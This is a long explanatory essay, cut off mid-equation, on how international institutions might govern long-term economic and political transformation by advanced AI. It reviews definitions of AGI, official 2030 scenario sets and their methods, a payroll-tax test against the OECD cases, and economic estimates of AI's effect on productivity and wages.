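# Governing the long-term transformation of society by advanced AI through international institutions

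## What the question is and why it is put to international institutions

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that learn from data or experience and use what they learn to produce predictions, text, decisions or actions. Many governments and researchers think that far more capable systems could change how economies grow, who earns income, which countries prosper and who holds power. A long-term transformation is a change on that scale that lasts for decades, well beyond the terms of the governments in office when it begins. International institutions, meaning the organisations, treaties and standing forums through which states act together, have started trying to anticipate such changes. It is far from clear that these institutions can do much about them, because most can advise states but not command them, and private companies build nearly all of the most capable systems.

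### The main terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The comparison goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who used it in 2016. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares Karnofsky's definition with three others and finds all four somewhat ambiguous, because it is unclear what would count as comparable to the industrial revolution. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, defined it as AI that transforms society by replacing people in half or more of economically useful work, a threshold that one could at least try to measure. AI that multiplied the pace of scientific discovery while most people kept their jobs might meet Karnofsky's definition but not the survey's.

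Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though here too sources set the threshold differently. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they assess with the cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) use broader criteria in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that compares policies and drafts standards. One version of AGI they describe would reach roughly human level on nine abilities, including handling objects and controlling robots. A highly capable system with no body could therefore meet the first definition but not this one.

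*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so it rejects human ability as the standard for AI and prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That may well be the better scientific measure, but comparing AI with humans is still useful for policy, because whether a machine displaces workers or shifts power depends on how well it does the things people now do.

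Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways AI might reach this level. It might do the same intellectual work as people but faster, on a larger scale or more accurately, or it might do kinds of intellectual work that people cannot do at all.

AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, while transformative AI is defined by its effects, which need not arrive at the same time as the abilities. The 2019 survey expressly allowed for many narrow systems to bring about a transformation without general intelligence. The effects can also lag behind the abilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 to assess the science, distinguishes the technology itself from access to it, its adoption by firms and its spread through the economy. Factories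 had electricity for decades before clear productivity gains appeared, because their owners first had to redesign them around electric motors.

### What AI can do in December 2026

Official figures on AI go out of date within months, so those from the middle of 2026 are best read as a minimum for what AI can do in December. In July 2026 the Panel reported a best score of 88% on the main tiers of FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI, up from 19% in January 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning at doctoral level, the best models scored around 95%, up from 36% in 2023. Epoch also combines many tests into a single index of ability. According to the Panel, scores on that index have risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. The leading models also work as agents, which plan and carry out long tasks on a computer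 with little supervision.

### Scenarios, forecasts and what counts as taking one seriously

A forecast states how likely an outcome is or when to expect it, as in "AGI has an even chance of arriving by such a year." A scenario is a consistent description of a possible future, which planners use to test policies rather than to predict what will happen. Hobbs and colleagues wrote four broad scenarios for 2030, from a stall in progress to systems that match or surpass people on most abilities, and declined to give any of them a probability. Britain's Government Office for Science did the same in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Their reasoning is that risk can be calculated, but under deep uncertainty even the range of outcomes is unknown and more data will not settle the matter, so it is sensible to ask how a policy would fare in several quite different worlds.

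The OECD team also asked its experts what they expected by 2030, and their answers fell within the two middle scenarios. This amounts to a loose forecast, and readers will be tempted to treat the outer two scenarios as unlikely, although the team found the evidence too weak to discount either.

People describe a great many futures for AI, and most of them deserve no place in a discussion of institutions. A scenario counts as taken seriously if at least one of these conditions holds:

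- an official body has planned with it;
- researchers have modelled it or argued for it in detail;
- states have debated it in an international forum.

The Government Office for Science's "Take-Off" scenario, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, meets the condition of official planning. A future in which weapons select their own targets meets the condition of state debate, since parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed it since 2014. It matters which condition a scenario meets, because a ministry may plan for something it thinks unlikely, and a careful model can rest on assumptions that nobody else shares. Passing the test shows that competent people have worked on a scenario, but it is not evidence that the scenario will happen.

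### Why act internationally at all

A country could simply regulate AI at home. Three considerations tell against leaving it there.

AI developed in one country affects people in others, and the developer neither pays for the harm nor collects all of the benefit. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) gives these effects, which economists call externalities, as a reason for international efforts. In 2026, for example, an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw that let remote attackers crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. As the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observed, attackers and defenders can use the same ability, so a release decision in one country exposes users of the software everywhere. Benefits also cross borders, as with the protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, which more than three million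 researchers use. A national regulator who counts only domestic costs and gains will tend to permit too much AI that harms people abroad and fund too little that benefits them. Strict rules in one place may also just move the work, since companies can look for a more permissive jurisdiction, as Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a book on AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas.

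Competition between countries makes this worse. If two states can each gain a lead by deploying powerful AI first, and each would suffer only part of the damage if something went wrong, both might prefer to go slowly together, but neither wants to go slowly alone. The Panel warned of a resulting "race to the bottom" and thought that rapid agreement on shared standards could mitigate it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race. In that model, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can raise the total risk because a state that feels safer deploys a less mature system sooner. These results come from a model and not from observing governments, but they suggest that sharing safety techniques, the easiest thing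 for rivals to agree on, may not be enough without some restraint on speed. Hatz also finds that scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, since AI has uses across the entire economy and is not a particular weapon.

Most states depend on AI systems that they did not build and cannot inspect. Of the 107 notable AI models that the Panel counted for 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 and those in China 35. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China held 15%. The Panel noted that a supplier who can withdraw computing power can use that ability to coerce. Dependent states have had little say in the rules so far. Chesterman cites a UN estimate from 2024 that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important governance initiatives, while a hundred or so states had joined none.

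These considerations call for different institutions. Slowing a race mainly requires the United States and China to take part, and perhaps a few other countries. Remedying dependence requires nearly every country to take part, and the two leading countries would have to give something up.

Another objection is that states are the wrong actors to ask. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and Chesterman argues that a small number of firms make the decisions that matter most (what to build, how fast, with what safeguards, when to release). When UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, they committed themselves to keeping their digital laws in line with international law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. The objection is strong but can be overstated, because American export controls on advanced chips have shown that a government can still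 constrain who gets the computing power for the most capable models. An international institution would mostly have to work through the few governments that have such power.

### What existing bodies can do, by law and in practice

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, can discuss and make recommendations on almost anything, but its recommendations do not bind states. It controls the UN's budget and can create new bodies, as it did with the Scientific Panel. In practice, its resolutions indicate what most governments regard as acceptable, and they sometimes start treaty negotiations.

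The Security Council's decisions bind all UN members under Article 25 of the UN Charter, and under Chapter VII the Council may impose sanctions or authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace. It has occasionally used this power to make something close to general law, as in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliged every state to legislate against terrorists and other private groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction. However, any of the five permanent members can veto a decision, and these include the United States and China, where companies train the leading AI models. The Council could conceivably act against a smaller state or a criminal group that misused AI, but it could act against the United States or China only if that country agreed.

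The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has two main instruments, surveillance and lending. Surveillance is a regular review of each member's economy. The Fund's founding agreement requires members to submit to it, but governments are free to ignore the resulting advice. Lending gives the Fund more influence because it can attach policy conditions to a loan. That influence is strongest over countries in financial trouble, so lending would be more useful for helping poorer states through a shock from AI than for influencing the states where the shock began.

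The OECD works through data, comparison and standards. Its convention allows binding decisions, but its 2019 AI principles are a recommendation with no legal force. Its advantage is that its members already agree on a good deal and can settle on a text quickly, but they do not include China.

A treaty creates duties only for the states that join it, and they can usually withdraw. A treaty body, such as a secretariat, a committee of experts or a conference of the parties, helps those states carry out their duties and may review their conduct or prepare further rules. Its powers depend on what its members agreed to in the treaty.

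Nearly all global rules on AI are non-binding. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that even where companies and civil society take part, states keep the final say over the agenda, the negotiations and what follows. Chesterman does not regard weak rules as worthless, and points out that human rights law grew from commitments that favoured wide membership over strong obligations, although that growth took decades.

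### Seven functions an AI institution might have

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) collects 49 proposals for new institutions and sorts them into seven intended functions. It also lists alternatives to creating an institution. States can regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad, apply existing international law, or adapt existing organisations. Maas and Villalobos warn that recent trends favour these less ambitious options. The seven functions are still a useful checklist for judging what any institution, old or new, could do.

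| Function | What the institution does | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Gives states a shared account of the facts, without prescribing a response | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Provides a place to bargain and to settle informal standards | Conferences of the parties to the UN climate convention |
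| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules and helps states to apply them | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Monitors, inspects, licenses or bans a dangerous activity | Safeguards inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Looks for weak points, gives early warning and coordinates the response | Financial Stability Board |
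| International joint research | Pools money and scientists for a common goal | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Supplies a technology or good to those who would otherwise go without | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance |

The functions require very different kinds of legal authority. The General Assembly can set up a scientific panel by resolution, and the OECD can draft a norm without asking anyone to ratify it. Enforcement, which a particularly large share of the proposals involve, requires either a treaty that the relevant states have joined or the Security Council's agreement. Some bodies combine functions. The IAEA, for example, inspects nuclear sites and also runs a fuel bank for states that need reactor fuel, which gives countries something in return for accepting inspection.

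The IAEA is also a warning that international institutions can take decades to gain their powers. States founded it in 1957, and it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took on a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The Additional Protocol expanded its verification powers again in 1997, forty years after its founding.

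## How official bodies write scenarios about AI

An institution that needs decades to gain its powers has to begin before anyone knows what it will face. Officials often prepare for this uncertainty by writing scenarios, as energy companies, defence planners and climate scientists did long before AI. Four sets of AI scenarios are especially useful here. Two come from public bodies, the OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues and the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*. The third is *The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The fourth, the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), addresses companies more than governments.

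### The method, step by step

The work starts with a list of factors that could change the course of events. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25, including a public backlash, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and a global recession, and kept nine. Each of the nine had to matter for large decisions and could not be mainly a cause or a consequence of the others. The team dropped job losses because it thought they depended largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The Government Office for Science chose six "critical uncertainties": capability, who has access to the best models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. An earlier edition had treated jobs as part of adoption, but the new one separates them because how widely firms use AI is a different matter from how many workers it replaces.

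The writers then combine the factors into consistent scenarios. In the earlier British edition, five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked each outcome against the others and discarded the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted to choose five of these. The Centre's nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, which its team cut to about ten.

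These cuts depend heavily on the writers' own opinions. The Centre for Future Generations excluded any US–China arms race in which AI had not yet automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not otherwise make AI so high a security priority. It also excluded scenarios in which powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) exist without large-scale misuse, which the team thought plausible but less relevant to policy. This is a reasonable way to limit the number of scenarios, but it means that readers cannot infer how dangerous open models are from how often they cause trouble in the scenarios.

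The writers then describe each scenario in enough detail for an official to imagine working in it, and officials test a policy against every scenario. The Government Office for Science suggests asking what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what to start, stop or change now. Its scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government so that departments can add their own. An action that helps in several scenarios gets higher priority, and one that helps in only one can be kept as a contingency plan.

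Last, officials choose indicators that would show which scenario is happening. The published exercises are weakest at this step. The British guidance tells departments to decide for themselves what to measure. The World Economic Forum gives starting values for several indicators, such as global unemployment of 5% and labour productivity growth of 1.5% a year, but uses only arrows to show where each would go by 2030, so it is hard to say how large a change would favour one scenario over another. The OECD scenarios include numbers, so readers can check them.

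### The four OECD cases

Hobbs and colleagues wrote scenarios that differ only in how fast the most capable AI systems improve up to 2030. They reviewed the literature, interviewed nine experts and extended past trends, using evidence available up to October 2025. Their paper does not represent the OECD's official views, so its scenarios count as taken seriously because researchers have argued for them in detail, not because OECD members are known to have planned with them.

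The team describes each case with two measures. One is a set of nine capability indicators, which the OECD still labels a beta version. They cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking (judging one's own reasoning), knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every indicator.

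The other measure, task length, comes from METR, a research group that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. Task length is how long a skilled person needs for the longest tasks that an AI system completes at least half the time. For software engineering, the team started from a task length of about two and a quarter hours, doubling every seven months.

| Case | AI in 2030 | Indicator scores | Length of software tasks by mid-2030 | Assumed trend |
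|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Handles short, clear tasks with much human help | 2 or 3 on all nine | 4 hours | Levels off at twice the 2025 length |
| Progress Slows | Assists with well-defined tasks of hours or days | 4 on language, 3 on six, 2 on the two physical ones | 2 days | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last |
| Progress Continues | Carries out month-long digital projects under broad direction | 4 on six, 3 on social interaction and the two physical ones | 24 days | Doubling time stays the same |
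| Progress Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people on most or all cognitive tasks | 5 on seven, 4 on the two physical ones | Over a month | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last |

A day in these estimates is 24 hours, so twenty-four days means 576 hours of human work, or more than fourteen weeks at forty hours a week. A reader who assumes eight-hour working days will underestimate the work described in the Progress Continues scenario by a factor of three.

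Each scenario has a plausible cause and a historical parallel. Progress might stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did around 1960, if larger training runs stopped producing worthwhile gains and investment dried up. It might slow, as the discovery of antibiotics did once researchers had found the easy ones. Progress Continues resembles Moore's law, the doubling of computer chips' power roughly every two years over five decades. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that developers could run training jobs with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, before electricity supply becomes a serious limit around 2030. Progress Accelerates resembles the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing, and the main reason to expect it is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. But the team points out that limited computing power or a shortage of new ideas could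 hold research back however good AI assistants become. It also cites a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20%, though the tools dated from early 2025.

Each case has two variants in which some abilities are ahead of or behind the rest. In "Digital-Only AI", for example, AI keeps improving at computer tasks but robots hardly improve, which would spare manual workers for longer. The variants of Progress Accelerates are AGI and superintelligence, both of which the team calls speculative. The paper's AGI is at human level on all nine indicators, while its superintelligence scores above 5 on seven and 5 on the two physical ones. The ordinary Progress Accelerates case falls short of AGI only in handling objects and controlling robots, so it already describes a world in which machines can do nearly all desk work.

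### What the other scenarios vary and leave out

The British scenarios are most useful where two of them share a level of capability. In both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can automate most of what a remote worker does by about 2030. In "Augmented Growth", law, custom and scarce computing power keep people involved in most tasks, overall unemployment stays stable and real wages grow as they did in the 2000s. In "Transformation Economy", two American companies supply most users, unemployment reaches recession levels and only half of the workers replaced by AI find new work. Falling wages then reduce consumer demand enough to almost cancel the expected growth. The outcomes differ because of market structure, institutions and employers' choices.

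In the scenarios from the British Government Office for Science, even the lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of 2026, so none is equivalent to Progress Stalls. The office also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, though it admits that regulation or distrust could keep adoption low even if capability were high. A ministry worried about being left behind would want a scenario for that case, but the set doesn't include one.

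The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios vary in how fast AI progresses and how many actors control it. They are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, and each has two endings. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate. In one ending, Europe has a competitive supplier of its own, and in the other, the companies threaten to withdraw from Europe to press for weaker rules there. Diplomacy ends either with a global licensing regime or with a pause that gradually breaks down as the powers lose trust in each other. The Centre deliberately says little about particular industries or day-to-day disruption.

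The World Economic Forum describes four futures for jobs, based on whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether the workforce is ready for it. In "The Age of Displacement", progress is fast and the workforce is unready, so unemployment soars and tax bases shrink. The scenarios suit an employer deciding how much to spend on training, but they are a poor guide for treaty-making because neither cooperation between states nor control over AI systems varies between them.

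| Scenario set | What varies | Runs to | Main omissions | How people have taken it seriously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | Speed of AI progress | 2030 | Effects on jobs, income and power | Detailed argument by researchers |
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties | 2030, with a short outlook to 2040 | A halt in progress; new UK policies | Planning by an official body |
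| Centre for Future Generations | Speed and concentration of development | 2032 at the latest | Changes within particular industries | Detailed argument by researchers |
| World Economic Forum | AI progress and workforce readiness | 2030 | Cooperation and AI safety as variables | Detailed argument, chiefly for business |

The British and Centre scenarios are difficult for an international body to use because both build international cooperation into the story. In "Augmented Growth", allies have already agreed on safety standards. An agency testing its own proposed treaty against that scenario would first have to remove the agreement, or it would be assuming the success it wants to examine.

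The four sets are also less independent than they look. Hobbs and Docherty, who worked on the OECD paper, contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, and Hobbs was among the outside experts who advised or reviewed the Government Office for Science. The OECD and British teams both draw on METR's data. Agreement among the scenarios therefore partly reflects the judgement of a small community.

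### One policy against four cases

Consider unemployment insurance that a government pays for with a tax on wages. If *u* is the share of the workforce drawing benefits and *r* is the benefit as a fraction of the average wage, the tax rate that balances the fund is:

*t* = *r* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

With benefits at half the average wage, the rate is 2.6% when 5% of the workforce is claiming, 5.6% when 10% is, and 12.5% when 20% is. The rate rises faster than unemployment because every worker who loses a job starts to draw benefits and stops paying in.

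The OECD cases describe what machines can do but do not model employment, which is a task for economic models. This test therefore requires added assumptions about work, and those used here come mainly from British scenarios with similar levels of capability.

**Progress Stalls.** Firms keep adopting existing AI, and displacement is modest enough for the fund to cover. The more likely danger is an ordinary recession after an investment bust, since a collapse in AI spending is one possible cause of the stall. A larger reserve would be enough to handle such a recession.

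In the "Progress Slows" scenario, the fund stays solvent but doesn't cover many of the people who lose out. In the British "Slow Burn" scenario, AI mostly affects junior and routine roles, sometimes only through reduced hiring. Young people who never got a first job have usually paid no contributions, so a typical scheme pays them nothing. It also pays nothing to workers who quickly find another job at much lower pay.

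**Progress Continues** needs two tests, because the same capability fits both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy". If people remain involved in most work, wages rise and the tax on employment brings in more. If firms replace people on a large scale, claims rise while revenue from labour falls, and the government has to raise the tax when employers already have good reason to automate, which could make the problem worse.

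Under **Progress Accelerates**, the scheme fails even though the country may be growing richer. In the British "Take-Off" scenario, unemployment exceeds recession levels during a boom, and a growing share of national income goes to the owners of capital, which a payroll tax does not reach. The government could tax profits or capital instead, but if the country imports its AI, much of the profit may arise abroad, and its finance ministry could not solve the problem alone.

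Extending cover to people entering the labour market and letting general tax revenue top up the fund both look worthwhile in most of the cases. Replacing the payroll tax altogether makes sense mainly in Progress Accelerates and the worse version of Progress Continues, so the legislature could set a trigger for it in advance, such as a sustained fall in wages as a share of national income. Statisticians would need to start tracking that share, and the hiring of young workers, now.

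### How the OECD cases have held up

The evidence behind the OECD cases is more than a year old, and Progress Stalls has already proved wrong as written. In February 2026, when the paper appeared, the best models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours with roughly 50% success, according to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science. That is three times the length at which the case assumed AI would level off until 2030. The steep rise in FrontierMath scores up to July 2026 also suggests that progress has not stalled as described. Progress could still stop now, and Hobbs and colleagues allow for rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. But a stall from today's level would leave much more capable systems in use than the stall they described, so policies would need to be tested again.

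The timeline in Progress Slows also looks too slow. It has AI completing software tasks that take two days, or 48 hours, by mid-2030. From 12 hours in February 2026, that takes only two more doublings. Even if the slowdown began then, with doublings of about nine and twelve months, AI would reach 48 hours around the end of 2027. A slowdown is still plausible, but the case needs a new starting point.

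Software has advanced faster than Progress Continues assumes. METR's figures rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months rather than every seven, as in the OECD's projection. On this evidence, Progress Continues is a cautious assumption for programming and mathematics.

The Progress Accelerates scenario has become considerably easier to believe since October 2025, but mainly for work on a computer, and these figures do not establish it. Developers can train AI most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, especially software and mathematics. The Government Office for Science warns that METR's measure does not show that AI can work as independently on messier tasks, or how fast firms will adopt it. The scenario also requires systems that keep learning on the job, manage lasting relationships with people and guide robots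 through complicated surroundings, and these figures do not measure those abilities.

The Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario has aged worst. In it, AI progress levels off further by late 2026, as developers run short of good data and investors lose interest. The Centre finished writing its five scenarios in April 2025, so events overtook this one in less than two years.

### Whether 2030 is far enough away

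Scenarios that stop in 2030 seem an odd basis for thinking about changes that last for decades. If states began negotiating a treaty today, it might not be in force by then. Climate scientists' pathways, which the Centre for Future Generations took as one of its models, run to 2100.

One reply is that the OECD cases describe levels of ability that AI could reach before or after 2030. Some of the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted expect slow progress until 2030 but still think AI will reach the level described in Progress Accelerates in later decades. In the team's own calculations, the date depends on how much faster each doubling comes than the last. AI would reach that level in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, in 2034 if each came 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration. The team chose 10%, which it calls "relatively arbitrary". A finance ministry could therefore use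 the case to plan for the 2030s without accepting that AI will reach that level by 2030.

Looking further ahead can be useful, despite the objection that it mostly adds guesswork. The Government Office for Science followed each scenario with a few paragraphs on 2040, warning that outcomes become much more uncertain over that period. In "Augmented Growth", which looks like a success in 2030, the customs and laws that kept people in their jobs may stop protecting them during the following decade. In "Slow Burn", a breakthrough after years of disappointment could catch institutions off guard.

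The replies are sound on the technology, but they do not make the scenarios good guides to its long-term consequences. Moving the date of a capability does not show how a tax system, an alliance or a balance of power would change after twenty years with it. An international institution would need scenarios, even rough ones, that start from one of these levels and trace the political and economic changes that follow.

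### Whether scenarios need probabilities

None of the four sets gives probabilities for its scenarios, and a minister with a limited budget might fairly complain about this. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion, saves $20 billion if Progress Accelerates comes true and is useless otherwise. It is worth buying if the chance of that scenario is above 5%, but the minister can't tell from the word "plausible" whether the chance is that high.

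These scenarios come without probabilities for several reasons. Hobbs and colleagues found that their experts disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions, so a precise figure would suggest knowledge that nobody has. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about the decisions that lead to each future rather than which future was most likely. The OECD cases do not cover every possibility, and the British scenarios can overlap or turn into one another, so probabilities for either set would not have to add up to 100%.

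Defenders can also say that the exercise is meant to find actions that work in every scenario, which does not require probabilities. The World Economic Forum lists such "no-regret" moves, including starting with small experiments, aligning technology with talent and strengthening trust. Hardly anyone would object to these. The approach is weak because advice that suits every future tends to be general and inexpensive to follow, while the hard decisions concern expensive measures that would help in only some futures.

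In practice, people who use scenarios make judgements of likelihood anyway. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the Government Office for Science's five scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and used only the three that include it. That was probably sensible, but it implied that the other two were unlikely without giving a probability. Similarly, for Takeoff, the fastest of its five scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations started from an estimate that AI would score 1.21 on a test of AI research skills by the end of 2025. This was also the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, though readers might have taken the fastest scenario for an extreme case.

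The critics have the stronger argument, but assigning probabilities to whole scenarios is the wrong remedy. It would be more useful to forecast measurable events, such as AI completing 48-hour software tasks by the end of 2027 or wages falling below a given share of national income by 2032. Officials could give rough ranges, show where forecasters disagree, and revise the forecasts every few months. If the OECD paper had included even one such forecast, its readers would have had a clear sign in February 2026 that the Progress Stalls scenario no longer deserved equal attention.

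## What economic models say about growth, wages and jobs

The OECD cases describe what machines could do but not how incomes would change, and economists' estimates of that differ enormously. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI set out the range. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined quantity of labour and capital used. Middle estimates put gross domestic product (GDP) 5–7% higher after the same period. In the scenario at the top of the range, machines take over every task and output rises roughly tenfold, but real wages fall sharply and the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, drops from about 60% toward zero.

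These are answers to different questions, and it helps to know where each one comes from.

### Where the numbers come from

The low figure is a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu. The Panel gives it as 0.71%, the number in the April 2024 draft of his paper, but the later abstract of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives 0.66%. Both figures are totals for the decade. Marginal Revolution's blog post on the draft, also titled *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), stresses that 0.71% over the decade is about 0.07% a year, and that 0.71 percentage points every year would have been a far more optimistic claim.

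The 7% comes from a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast and amounts to about 0.7 points of extra growth a year. Other middle estimates are similar. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of extra total factor productivity growth of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year from Aghion and Bunel, and 0.25 to 0.6 points from Filippucci, Gal and Schief.

The tenfold figure appears to come from an illustration in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) and is not a forecast. Korinek and Suh assume ten units of capital for every unit of labour and raise the share of tasks that machines can do from zero to one. Output rises elevenfold, but the starting point is an economy in which machines do nothing, unlike today's. Their formula implies that wages peak at almost seven times their starting level, when machines can do a little over 80% of tasks,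 and then fall by about 85%, back to where they began. Workers end up with one eleventh of income, or 9%. The labour share falls to zero only in the paper's separate simulations over time, which start from a labour share of 66% and let capital keep growing after machines can do everything. The Panel seems to have conflated the two exercises.

In a survey by Karger and colleagues, the median forecast for TFP growth from all causes is about 1.2% a year by 2030. The Panel also cites this figure but describes it as AI's contribution to TFP. TFP growth was already 0.97% in 2025, so the forecast increase is closer to a quarter of a point.

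The corrected range is still very wide, and averaging its two ends would be meaningless because one is a forecast for a single decade and the other is a thought experiment with no date.

### Acemoglu's sum

Economists who study automation usually treat production as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. In these models, AI matters to the extent that it makes some tasks cheaper. Acemoglu relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. Under this theorem, if the cost of a small part of the economy falls, overall productivity rises by that part's share of output times the proportional saving. If tasks worth 5% of GDP become 10% cheaper, the economy gets about 0.5% more from the same resources.

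The estimate needs four inputs. About 19.9% of tasks are exposed to AI. Firms will find it profitable to use AI in about 23% of those within ten years. Where they do, they save 27% of labour costs, and labour makes up 57% of the cost of the task. So:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

Small revisions later brought this down to 0.66%. The draft also argued for a figure under 0.55%, because the measured savings come mostly from tasks that are easy for AI, and harder tasks that depend on context should yield smaller savings.

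Anyone can change the inputs, and it is worth doing to see which of them matter.

| Assumption | Tasks exposed | Share of those where firms use AI | Labour cost saved | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Firms use AI in half the exposed tasks | 19.9% | 50% | 27% | 1.5% |
| Firms use AI in all of them | 19.9% | 100% | 27% | 3.1% |
| Twice the exposure, full use, larger saving | 39.8% | 100% | 50% | 11.3% |

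The 27% saving has held up reasonably well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which productivity gains were usually 15% to 30% in workplace experiments and 20% to 60% in controlled studies. The other two inputs look too low. The 23% depends on what AI costs to run, and *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF staff note by Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), reports that the price of using some frontier models has since fallen by more than 99%. The exposure figure dates from when AI could complete software tasks lasting minutes, and it can now complete tasks lasting hours.

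Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, redid the sum with new data. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did realistic tasks from their professions, either without AI or with one of thirteen models of different ages and sizes. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. Projecting such gains forward, Merali replaced the 27% with 175% and dropped the 23% altogether:

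0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199, or about 20% over ten years

That is nearly thirty times Acemoglu's result from the same equation, and it is probably too high. It treats 175% as a cost saving, but a saving cannot exceed 100% of the cost. If the 175% is a rise in output per hour, it corresponds to a cost saving of about 64%, and the equation then gives about 7%. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes, and these changes are large.

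In the experiment, however, AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing but by only $0.34 on tasks with several steps and outside tools, and the second gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants had only a chatbot with limited access to tools, so the gap may well be smaller with the agents of late 2026. The finding on quality may be more durable. Larger models did better work on their own, but people using them did not hand in better work than people using smaller ones. Participants seem to have stopped once the result was good enough.

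On current evidence, a gain of a few per cent over the decade is easier to defend than 0.66%. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the deeper objection that the paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but its equation leaves out the most important channels, above all AI's use in research. The post argues that even a modest shift toward computing in research could double the growth rate of productivity. The objection is fair, because the equation counts savings on things people already do and can't count drugs or industries that don't exist yet. It is unclear whether this omission matters within ten years, since new products also take time to spread.

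### Why a few remaining tasks can hold back the rest

For changes too large for Hulten's theorem, economists need a rule for how tasks fit together. Korinek and Suh use a standard one. Suppose machines do a share *a* of all tasks and people do the rest. Let *m* be the amount of each machine task that gets done, *h* the amount of each human task, and *Y* total output. Leaving out a constant for the general level of technology:

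*Y* = [*a* × *m*^((*s*−1)/*s*) + (1−*a*) × *h*^((*s*−1)/*s*)]^(*s*/(*s*−1))

The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When *s* is close to zero, it hardly does. For example, a hospital with unlimited diagnosis but no nurses cannot treat patients. If *s* is above 1, enough of one task can replace another entirely. Korinek and Suh generally assume that *s* is below 1.

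At *s* = 0.5 the exponents become −1 and the formula is simple:

*Y* = 1 / (*a*/*m* + (1−*a*)/*h*)

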